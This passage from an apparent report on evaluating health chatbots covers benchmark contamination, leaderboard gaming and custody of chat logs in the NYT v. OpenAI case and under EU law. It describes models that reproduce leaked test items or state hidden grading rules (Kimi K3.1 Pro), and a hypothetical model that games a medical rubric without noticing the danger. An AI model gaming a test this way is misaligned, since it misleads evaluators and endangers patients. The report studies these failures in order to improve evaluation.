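Drift can also look like a change in the model. In the example with three groups, suppose winter fevers double the share of questions about children's medicines from 2% to 4%, while the share of other health questions falls from 80% to 78%. The overall failure rate rises by almost a quarter, from 0.17% to 0.21%, although the chatbot answers each kind of question as well as before. Williams and colleagues based their GPT-5.4 forecast on conversations from 11 December to 31 January and checked it against conversations from 12 to 26 March. A health forecast using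 the same dates would have been based on one part of the flu season and checked against another.

An evaluator can separate the two effects by calculating the failure rate for each group and combining the rates with the same weights in both periods. The fixed-weight figure shows whether the answers got better or worse, and the figure with current weights shows how often users now receive a bad answer. A regulator would need both figures and the rates for each group, because the overall rate can fall while the rate for children's medicines rises.

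## Contamination: when models have already seen the test

Even a correctly weighted sample gives a misleading score if the tested model has already seen the material or finds it during the test, a problem researchers call *contamination*. A model can also recognise that it is being tested, even when the questions are private and new to it, but that is a separate problem. The parent's question about ibuprofen could reach a model by five routes.

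| Route | How it could happen | Does keeping the test secret prevent it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published items | A company's web crawler copies the published question and rubric into training data | Yes |
| Paraphrases | The training data contain the same problem in other words | Only if the paraphrase came from the test |
| Search during the test | The model looks up the question and finds the rubric online | Yes |
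| Tuning towards the test | The developer trains on similar questions, or releases whichever version scores best | Partly |
| Earlier training on the logs | The company trains on the parent's conversation, and an evaluator later picks it for the test | No |

Suppose a model would get 60% of new questions right. It has seen 20% of the items in a test and gets 90% of those right, so its reported score is

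0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66%

Suppose a model would get 60% of a test's items right without having seen any of them, but it has seen 20% of the items and gets 90% of those right. It scores 66%, ahead of a better model that has seen none of the items and scores 63%. The inflation is the share of items seen multiplied by the gain on those items, here 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. If the first model would have got 88% right anyway, the same exposure would add only 0.4 points. Contamination therefore matters most on hard tests and between closely ranked models.

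### The dispute over Chatbot Arena's data

On the website Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, ranks models by these votes. The test should be hard to memorise because users keep asking new questions, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that some developers could prepare for it much better than others. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models are ranked on the site.

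A company that serves its own model to the site sees every question the model receives. Singh and colleagues counted the contests each company's models took part in and estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Some companies also entered unannounced versions of their models, which brought in more questions. Meta tested 27 such versions before it released Llama 4.

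To find out whether such data help, the team trained three copies of a small model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from the Arena. They then had GPT-4o compare each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a general exam, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the gain did not carry over to that test. Some Arena questions also repeat, and 7.3% of those the team received in December 2024 came back word for word in January.

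In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the paper's reported 112% gain came from a static test judged by a model, with no human votes. The objection is fair. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with the Arena's, but a correlation across existing models doesn't show that a gain from tuning would carry over to the Arena. Still, the experiment shows that questions from a group of users help a model with other questions from the same group.

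LMArena also put the share of open models at 40.9%. The paper's estimates for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides are closer on this than the argument suggests. They mainly disagree about whether the arrangement is fair. LMArena says any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that it shows the best models more often because users prefer them.

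Testing many versions also lets a developer benefit from luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. LMArena replied, correctly, that the difference was within the margin of error, but a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores will on average publish one that is too high. LMArena estimates this effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it fades as new votes arrive. The blogger Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply ignored the main problem, that companies could enter dozens of models without publishing the lower scores. LMArena also sells developers evaluations that include samples of the feedback data.

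A company with its own chatbot has a much larger advantage of this kind. A health set drawn from ChatGPT's logs would resemble millions of conversations that OpenAI can learn from and its rivals can't. Training on those conversations isn't cheating if it makes ChatGPT safer for the parents who use it. *LiveBench* (2024), a test with regularly updated questions, treats practice on the same kind of task as fair and copying the test questions into training data as contamination. But a comparison between ChatGPT and a rival on that health set would partly measure access to the logs.

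Developers can also tune a model to a test without using its questions. The doctors who advise OpenAI on ChatGPT's answers also advise it on rubrics. They have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and a model trained on their feedback can learn what a rubric is likely to reward.

### Copied and reworded questions

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found direct evidence that test questions had entered training data. It examined four public *base models*, which have had only the first and largest stage of training. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with the correct answer, without being given any part of it. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of HumanEval, a coding test, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science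 test. It also reproduced a typing error in one of the problems.

The researchers then gave every leaked item a score of zero. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first place to last. Scoring these items as zero assumes that the model could not have answered them without the leak, so the reversal is less conclusive than it looks. The same rule would give the model in the earlier example 48%, well below its true 60%. On OpenBookQA, the published figures imply that ERNIE was right on 97% of the questions it did *not* reproduce. Either it could have answered most of the questions without the leak, or those questions had leaked too and it didn't reproduce them. The leak is certain, but it is unclear how much it raised ERNIE's score.

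Rubrics can leak as well. In a test of computer tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden grading rules that its instructions didn't contain on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. When asked to list its instructions for harmonising a tune, K3.1 Pro added the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. It might have guessed these, since music textbooks give standard ranges, but guessing doesn't easily explain the rise from one task to nine. A model that had learned the ibuprofen rubric might ask about kidneys and pink medicine whenever a child had a fever, and score well without noticing the danger.

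Rewording a test question doesn't remove the benefit a model gets from having seen it. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) showed this with 2,048 invented programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on a private fact that no model could work out, so a model that hadn't seen the fact had a 25% chance of guessing correctly. Singh trained two versions of each of two models, showing each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, so that he could compare the same task with and without exposure. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points on the original wording and by 3.2 to 10.3 on paraphrases. These amounts depend on his training settings, so they aren't estimates for commercial models.

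Companies usually look for leaked questions by searching their training data for matching strings of text, which misses paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched by meaning instead. They used the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish everything, and had another model judge whether the closest matches posed the same problem. They found at least one match for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming contest questions, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming questions. The best standard filter would have removed 6.5% of the CodeForces matches, and all the filters together would have removed about 11%.

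Some of this is ordinary learning. One MBPP problem asks for a program that flattens a nested list, which any programming course might cover, just as any pharmacology textbook warns that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys. But even rare paraphrases had a large effect. The team trained models on data in which four examples in 10,000 were paraphrases of questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Scores rose by 10–11 points on *other* MuSR questions, which had no paraphrase in the data.

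### Answers found during the test

A model with web access can find the answers while it takes the test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face. Blocking Hugging Face reduced accuracy on those questions by about 15%. The overall score would change by half a point at most, which matters only when the leading models are very close in score.

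Medical questions are more exposed because exam-preparation sites copy them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) ran web searches for 513 MMLU questions and found matching text with the right answer for 13.8% of them. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent from Alibaba on six sets of medical questions. The agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in the most exposed set, which comes from Indian entrance exams.

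Finding an answer doesn't always change the score, though. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 US medical licensing questions, but it got 99% right with search and 97% without, so those pages can't have helped much. Wang and colleagues' highest estimate of score inflation, 4%, comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of them, which could have added two points at most. The rest of the estimate seems to depend on comparing questions that brought up suspicious links with questions that didn't, and one group may have been easier.

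### Conversations that were training data first

A question taken from a production log has been in the company's files since the user typed it, possibly for months before an evaluator picks it. Most consumer chatbots are trained on user conversations by default, so the model may have learned from the question before it was chosen for the test. Keeping the finished test set secret doesn't prevent this. The problem is specific to evaluations built from production data, because people who invent a question can be fairly sure that no model has seen it, at least until they publish it or send it to a model.

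A thumbs-down makes the overlap more likely, because it gives the company a reason to train on the conversation and an evaluator a reason to test on it. A model trained on the parent's conversation with a corrected answer may pass this item and still miss the danger to a child with a different illness. Training can also lower the score if the data contain the original answer, because the model may learn to repeat the bad dose.

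The exposure is also one-sided. If the 66% in the earlier example came from a test drawn from the first company's own logs, only that company's model would get the extra six points. A test set chosen from one model's failures is biased against that model, but that bias may not cancel the advantage from exposure.

Respecting users' privacy settings can increase the overlap between test and training data. Williams and colleagues, for example, replayed only conversations that OpenAI may also train on. A company could solve this by setting aside a random share of accounts before any training and drawing its tests only from them. It should split the data by account, not by conversation, because a parent may ask about the same child in several conversations. Outsiders would still have to trust the company to keep the two groups apart.

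OpenAI says it doesn't train models on conversations in ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. Its models would therefore be less likely to have seen tests built from those conversations, but clinicians who read the promise may not expect anyone to test models on their conversations either.

WildChat is exposed to contamination by several of these routes. OpenAI's models answered the original conversations, and anyone has been able to train on them since they were published. Sheahan and Carroll do not report checking their replays for contamination. This is less worrying for OpenAI's models, because the prediction errors that Sheahan and Carroll measured against production already include any distortion from contamination.

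### How each defence fails

Some test makers add a *marker string*, a unique run of characters that developers can search for to remove the test from their training data. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that this works only if developers look for the string, and won't stop a developer who wants a higher score. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a marker string, but ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base still reproduced 34.6% of its main set. The string is also lost when someone copies a single question without it.

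*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) puts the mark in the wording instead. A model rewrites the questions to include a hidden statistical pattern, and a test maker can later look for traces of that pattern in other models. This is a poor fit for real conversations because it replaces the parent's own words.

A hidden test set keeps the items off the web. *WildBench* (2024), a test built from WildChat, permanently withholds part of WildChat and publishes a separate validation set. But OpenAI's models answered the withheld conversations too, so OpenAI has already received them, though it may not have kept or used them. Testing can also expose a hidden set, because an evaluator usually has to send the questions to a commercial model's servers, where the company can record them. If the evaluator uses the same 500 questions before every release, the company will already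 have received them by the second test.

Evaluators can replace the questions regularly so that a leaked item soon stops affecting scores, but *LiveBench* acknowledges that a limited fraction of its questions is likely to be contaminated for all recent models. Rotation is also expensive when experts write the rubrics. LexRubric's 649 items cost about $154,000, and a health set of that size might need replacing several times a year. Scores from different versions aren't comparable unless the evaluator keeps some items in both or runs the old models on the new questions.

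Another defence is to use only material from after a model's *training cutoff*, the date its training data end. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes LiveBrowseComp, a test with questions only about facts from the previous 90 days. Without web access, every model got less than 2% right. With web access, they scored about 25–40 points lower than on BrowseComp, an older test of the same kind. People solved similar numbers of questions on both, so the new questions probably weren't harder.

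A company can easily get fresh chat logs, but they protect against contamination less than fresh news does, because a new conversation can contain an old question. Parents also asked about ibuprofen last year, for example, and users in the Arena repeat questions. To compare several models, an evaluator needs conversations from after the latest training cutoff among them. By the time doctors have written the rubrics, the next models may have trained on data from those months.

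Contracts can forbid people from sharing a test or training on it. Wang and colleagues recommend requiring users to register and agree not to redistribute the test. But Han and colleagues found that their agents had used an unrestricted copy of Humanity's Last Exam that a third party had uploaded. A contract binds only the people who sign it, and a breach is hard to prove. Still, when an evaluator has to send hidden questions to a company's servers, the company's promise not to keep them may be the only protection.

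OpenAI released HealthBench Professional openly. Publication can't have affected the scores at launch, but it can affect those of every later model, including the 22 that *InclusionMed* tested. To prevent this, developers would have to filter the test conversations out of their training data. Anyone who tests a model with web access would also need to block copies of the test or check which pages the model visited.

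### Publication against secrecy

Publishing a test lets outsiders find its mistakes. The second doctor could correct the ibuprofen rubric only because they could read it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues needed the original cases to trace a headline failure rate to four of them. Researchers also need the questions to detect copying, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* did. Yet only 104 of the 388 health benchmarks that *InclusionMed* collected came with enough material for others to reproduce the results directly.

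The case for secrecy is that publication can't be undone. Once the ibuprofen question is online, nobody can be sure that a later model wasn't trained on it, and the family's privacy is harder to protect.

Which risk matters more depends on the purpose of the test. A hospital choosing between two chatbots should worry more about uneven leaks, because a model that has seen more of the test can outrank a better one. A faulty rubric is the greater concern for a regulator asking whether any chatbot is safe, because every model could pass while recommending the same dangerous dose to parents.

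A common compromise is to publish a sample of the questions and hide the rest. Outsiders can check the style of the questions and the grading, and a model that has memorised the sample should do better on it than on the hidden part. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this idea by training Olmo 3 on half of a set of questions, with worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5, and then evaluating it on both halves.

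| Test | Gain on the half used in training | Gain on the unseen half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | About 20 points | About 20 points |
| MBPP (basic programming) | 17 points | 9 points |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 11.5 points | 6.5 points |

Tuning on 125 MuSR questions raised the score on the hidden half as much as on the public half. An evaluator who compared the halves would have found no gap and concluded that the model was uncontaminated. Some of the gain may be real improvement, since the model had been trained on a stronger model's reasoning. But scores on related tests mostly didn't rise, although the comparison test for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance. So while a gap between the public and hidden parts is good evidence of memorisation, the absence of one doesn't rule out tuning.

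To detect tuning, an evaluator needs questions that differ from the public sample in more than their wording. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the changed ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Without a human check like LiveBrowseComp's, the drops could be partly because the changed tasks are harder. For a health set, doctors could change the child's illness or the earlier medicine, so that a memorised warning about kidneys would no longer earn the points.

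The public sample could also be small and come from users who agreed to publication. The evaluator could publish the hidden items after retiring them, if those users also agreed, so that outsiders could check the grading behind past scores. They would find any mistakes late, perhaps after a regulator had relied on the scores, so someone independent still has to read the hidden items while they are in use.

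## Developers, courts and regulators as holders of the data

Independent reviewers can check hidden test items only if the holder agrees or is legally required to let them. A *custodian* stores the conversations and decides who may use them and how. For most production logs, this is the company that runs the chatbot. But an American court has required OpenAI to give the newspapers suing it access to millions of conversations, and EU regulators will soon be able to request ChatGPT's data too.

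Four tests help in comparing custodians:

- *Independence*: does the custodian lose anything if a study finds that the chatbot gives dangerous advice?
- *Security*: how many people can reach the conversations, and what happens to someone who leaks them?
- *Competence*: can the custodian draw a proper sample, run models on it and recognise a dangerous dose?
- *Accountability*: can the people in the conversations find out what the custodian does with them, object, and get a remedy?

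These aims conflict because every outsider given access for the sake of independence is another person who could leak the parent's conversation about ibuprofen.

### Leaving the data with the developer

The company needs its own copy of the logs to run the product, so giving them to an outside custodian creates a second copy that could leak. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of leaking each year, the chance of at least one leak within ten years rises from just under 10% to 18%.

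The company also has information that a transcript leaves out, such as the chatbot's hidden instructions, its chain of thought and whatever it had stored about the user. If the parent had mentioned the kidney disease in a different conversation months earlier, only someone with the stored facts could tell that the chatbot's answer should have accounted for it. The company can also sample last week's conversations, whereas in the New York Times case the newest conversations in the sample were about a year old when the judge ordered OpenAI to hand them over.

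A developer can limit what its own staff see. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it always de-identifies conversations before analysing their content, and that nobody on the team behind its study of a million messages was allowed to read them.

The main objection to a developer holding the data is that it chooses the sample, the graders and what to publish. It could make each choice for a respectable reason and still end up with a flattering result. For example, leaving out chats with attachments might lower the measured rate of dangerous doses from 60 to 45 per 100,000, and a grader that misses doses that are only slightly too high might lower it again to 25. The developer could then publish only the percentage improvement since last year. An outsider who suspected a problem couldn't redo the analysis.

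Companies can partly answer this objection by committing to forecasts before a release and publishing how they turn out, as OpenAI did with its replays even when the results contradicted its researchers' hypotheses. But the company still decides what to forecast, and it uses the same grader for the forecast and the outcome, so comparing them can't reveal the grader's mistakes. An accurate forecast is good evidence that the company can predict its own measurements, but outsiders still have to trust that it measures the right things.

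A stricter procedure would require less trust in the company. Before the release, the company would publish the full list of behaviours it was forecasting, along with hashes of the grader's instructions and the list of sampled conversations. Changing either file would change its hash, so an auditor who saw the files later could confirm that the company hadn't swapped them. The company would also commit to publishing every outcome, including unfavourable ones. The auditor would still have to judge whether the sample was fair.

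Users have some power over a developer because they can change their settings, delete their chats or move to a rival. But they usually can't find out whether the developer has tested a model on their conversations, which makes it hard for them to object.

### How 20 million conversations became evidence

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their models. Other news organisations and a group of authors brought related claims. In May 2024 the news organisations asked for ChatGPT logs related to their content, to see whether the chatbot had reproduced it. OpenAI replied that it couldn't easily search the logs. The company compresses old conversations for storage, and finding every mention of the newspaper would have meant decompressing billions of them.

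In January 2025, the court raised a concern that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete the evidence, according to a *Proposed Order* on conversation sampling (2025). The surviving logs would then understate the copying. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's *Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise delete. These included chats that users had chosen to delete, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

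District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright. The ongoing duty ended in October 2025 with the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

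The two sides also argued about the size of the sample. The news organisations proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. They and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant. At the lower figure, and with random sampling, the three sizes would have given these results:

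| Conversations sampled | Relevant ones expected | Margin of error (95%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 | ±2% |
| 120 million | 1,200 | ±6% |
| 20 million | 200 | ±14% |

The extra 100 million conversations would have made the estimate more precise, but 20 million were enough to show roughly how common copying was.

In August 2025 the news organisations sent OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million conversations, which they had chosen using metadata, such as dates, that OpenAI had supplied. The sample came from consumer accounts and, according to Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025), covered December 2022 to November 2024. Evaluators could choose samples the same way. An outsider can then pick the conversations without reading them, and the company can't drop those that make it look bad unless it has left them out of the metadata.

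In October OpenAI said it would search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. For the rest, it proposed using classifiers to count what people did with ChatGPT. The news organisations wanted all 20 million conversations. The two sides disagreed about whether OpenAI had already promised to hand over the full sample, but in a further *Order* on 7 November Wang said the disagreement didn't matter and told OpenAI to produce all of it. Wang wrote that OpenAI had not explained why de-identification and the existing *protective order*, which restricts how the parties may use evidence, were not enough to protect users. Wang also cited a music publishers' case against Anthropic in which another judge had ordered Anthropic to produce a full sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered that sample voluntarily.

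Wang refused to reconsider in December, partly because of OpenAI's defence. OpenAI relies on *fair use*, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, and argues that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles. Ordinary conversations help test that claim. If the parent's conversation had been in the sample, it would have been relevant as an example of use unrelated to the New York Times.

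### The ruling of 5 January 2026

OpenAI appealed to Stein. It said its de-identification tool wasn't designed to remove private details that don't directly identify anyone, such as medical or financial information. It also said the users had no part in the case and no chance to object, and that the court had ignored a less intrusive alternative. Its best precedent was *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 appeal over thousands of wiretapped conversations. In that case, the appeals court said a protective order was not sufficient because it wouldn't stop the first disclosure to the other parties and to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency.

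Stein rejected the appeal. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he found that the smaller sample, the de-identification and the protective order together gave users enough protection, and that no authority required the court to choose the least burdensome method. He considered the wiretap case different because investigators had recorded people secretly and perhaps illegally, whereas ChatGPT's users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily.

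According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Stein found Wang's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". That standard is deferential, so the decision doesn't require every judge to order the same disclosure. Another judge in the same district had earlier told the weight-loss company Noom to search its customers' chats for relevant terms instead of producing every chat.

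OpenAI says it has complied. It gives the plaintiffs access under controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant conversations. Custody is divided because OpenAI stores the logs but the judge decides who may see them.

### More logs, and the position now

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as anonymous and recently discovered, and reports that the parties would discuss privacy protections in a confidential settlement conference.

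In July, the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They accused the company of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicted the company's earlier statements. If they are right, OpenAI misled a court about what it could do with its own logs, and a researcher who relies on the company's cooperation would have even less chance of discovering that they had been misled.

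In a brief filed on 23 October, OpenAI said its expert found 24 instances of verbatim copying in the sample of 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI says the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates.

Finding 24 copies in 20 million conversations gives a rate of 1.2 per million. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.8 and 1.8 per million. OpenAI can fairly call this rare, but it keeps tens of billions of logs, and at the same rate 20 billion conversations would contain 24,000 copies. The count also depends on what the expert treated as verbatim and on what de-identification left in the text. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, the plaintiffs complained that redactions had hidden the names of news outlets and journalists, which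 made the logs harder to search.

The court has not settled the copyright question. In *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, Rijo (2026) reported on 2 November that the publishers were still waiting for a decision on summary judgment, a ruling on legal issues without a full trial.

### What the case means for users and evaluators

OpenAI's users did not have to consent before strangers could examine their conversations. The court gave their privacy less weight than that of people whose phones the government had tapped, partly because they had used ChatGPT voluntarily. But someone who asks a chatbot about a sick child does not thereby agree to help a newspaper's expert witness. If OpenAI kept 20 billion conversations, each had about a one in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, and users would have had no easy way to find out whether theirs were included.

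Privacy settings also gave less protection than they seemed to. While the preservation order was in force, OpenAI had to keep chats even if users deleted them. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports that, after Stein's ruling, the news organisations also asked for deleted chats.

By contrast, Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's chats with OpenAI's models. The newspaper had lawyers to argue that some of those chats revealed reporters' confidential work. OpenAI argued for the users, but it also had an interest in keeping the logs from its opponents. Before ruling, a judge could appoint a lawyer to speak only for the users.

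The court is more independent than any developer, since the judge gains nothing from a high or low rate of copying. Its competence depends on the experts each side hires. These rival teams examine the same sample and have good reason to look for each other's mistakes, which is scrutiny that developers' own studies rarely face.

Yet the case produced little that an evaluator of health advice could use. The plaintiffs were looking for copied articles, and the protective order restricts use of the logs to the litigation, so nobody may pass the medical conversations to a group of doctors. The 88 million extra logs come from before the filter, when copying was presumably more common, so they can't show how often it happens now. Almost 20 months passed between the first request and Stein's ruling, and OpenAI replaced its models several times in that period. The full version of OpenAI's October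 brief is also under seal, but an evaluation is most useful when outsiders can read its method and results.

A lawsuit over a harmed child could produce more relevant evidence, but lawyers would look for conversations that helped prove or disprove the claim. A settlement might also end the work before anyone had calculated how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

### Europe's new powers over ChatGPT

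Regulators can act without a lawsuit. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. The company must assess and reduce risks to children, elections, fundamental rights and users' health, among others, and pay for independent audits.

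The extra duties do not apply yet. OpenAI has four months from notification, until January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Two other reports wrongly give earlier dates. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the end of November, and *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (PPC Land, 2026) gives the end of December.

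Article 40 of the DSA then opens three routes to the company's data.

| Who can ask | What they can get | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Commission and the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán | Data they need to check whether OpenAI obeys the DSA | They may use the data only for that purpose |
| Researchers vetted by the Irish regulator | Data for studying systemic risks or OpenAI's measures against them | The request must be necessary and proportionate |
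| Other qualifying researchers, including those at non-profits | Data that are publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface | No use for private conversations |

Ireland is in charge because OpenAI's European headquarters are there. To qualify as vetted, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show they can keep the data secure and promise to make their results free to read. If the Irish regulator approves an application, it sends OpenAI a request for the data. OpenAI then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must suggest another way to meet the request.

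A team studying dangerous advice on children's medicines would have a good argument for vetted access, because the DSA lists serious harm to people's physical well-being among the systemic risks. The regulator would still have to decide whether the team needed the text of the conversations or only statistics about them. Vetted access is new and has started slowly. According to PPC Land, Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and the applicants had withdrawn six of them.

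Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. That study concerns public information and clicks, whereas a request for people's private health questions would raise much harder issues under the GDPR.

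### Are chats without a search covered?

ChatGPT may answer the parent's question from what it learned in training, without searching the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions in the designation. It is therefore unclear whether the rules cover a conversation without a search.

Earlier designations suggest a narrow reading. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging, and WhatsApp for its public Channels feature. OpenAI could argue that a private chat with no search resembles a message more than a search.

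Vermeulen and Lemoine support a broader reading by pointing to Article 34, which requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", which may include the chat function. The analogy with WhatsApp is also imperfect. WhatsApp users choose between a Channel and a private message, whereas ChatGPT users type everything into the same box and the model often determines whether to search. Under the narrow reading, a change to the model could take a parent's question about ibuprofen outside the regulator's reach, even if the parent did nothing differently.

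The narrow reading would also create a coverage error. If ChatGPT gives worse medical advice when it doesn't search, a regulator limited to conversations with a search would underestimate the failure rate. The Commission could avoid this by stating, before the first risk assessment, that it expects OpenAI to cover conversations both with and without a search.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission separate powers over developers of general-purpose models. The Commission exercises them through its AI Office and has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the office can demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can ask for access through an API or other technical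 means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Neither article mentions users' conversations. The office could argue that "additional information" includes a sample of logs, for example if a developer had cited its own log studies as proof that a model was safe. A request for the results and methods of those studies would be easier to defend because it would expose fewer people. These articles give researchers no right of access.

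The AI Act is therefore clearest about access to the model, and the DSA about access to data on its use. A replay needs both, and the Commission may be able to get them under Article 72 of the DSA, which lets it order a designated company to give access to its databases and algorithms. It could then choose a random sample of prefixes and have OpenAI run the next model on them, but only to check compliance with the DSA. It couldn't simply request logs under Article 40 and pass them to the AI Office for a different investigation.

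These powers make the Commission far more independent of OpenAI than any researcher the company invites. But it may not have the people it needs to run a replay or the doctors to grade the answers. It can also be slow. The Commission designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024 and fined it two years later for failing to assess the risk of illegal products. At that pace, a decision about ChatGPT would come in 2028 and concern models that few people still used.

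### Objections to state custody

If a regulator stored millions of conversations, other parts of the government might want them. In its court filing, OpenAI mentions people who ask ChatGPT about their immigration status, and an immigration agency could use the stored conversations to find them. Police can already demand a suspect's chats from a company, but a large collection would let officials search for people they had no reason to suspect. The appeals court in *Rajaratnam* saw disclosure to a government agency as a harm in itself.

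The DSA partly addresses this objection by limiting how regulators may use the data, and legislators could strengthen that limit by forbidding use of the data against anyone in the conversations. But a later government could repeal the rule while the regulator still held the data. It is safer for the regulator to examine conversations on the company's systems and keep only the results. If the regulator must keep text, it should delete that text once the inquiry and any appeals are over.

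Breaches are the second danger, and governments can suffer them too. OpenAI's filing cites a 2006 case in which AOL released the searches of 650,000 users without their names. New York Times reporters identified one user from her searches. AOL had published the data deliberately, but a thief could identify people the same way from stolen health conversations.

A regulator can limit how many people a leak would harm by taking far fewer conversations than the plaintiffs did in New York. The plaintiffs needed 20 million because they were looking for something that occurred perhaps once in 100,000 conversations. A regulator who wanted to know whether more than one in 1,000 answers about children's medicines was dangerous could start with 3,000 conversations on that subject, since finding no dangerous answers among them would put the upper bound on the rate at about 0.1%. A leak would still be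 terrible for the families whose conversations were in the sample.

People who know that the state may read their chats may also stop asking about addiction, abortion or abuse. Some would lose the only advice they felt able to seek. The missing questions would also distort the evaluation. If 2% of health questions are highly sensitive, and the chatbot fails on 2% of those and 0.1% of the rest, its overall failure rate is 0.138%. If half of the sensitive questions disappear, the rate falls to 0.119%, and the chatbot looks safer even though its answers are no better.

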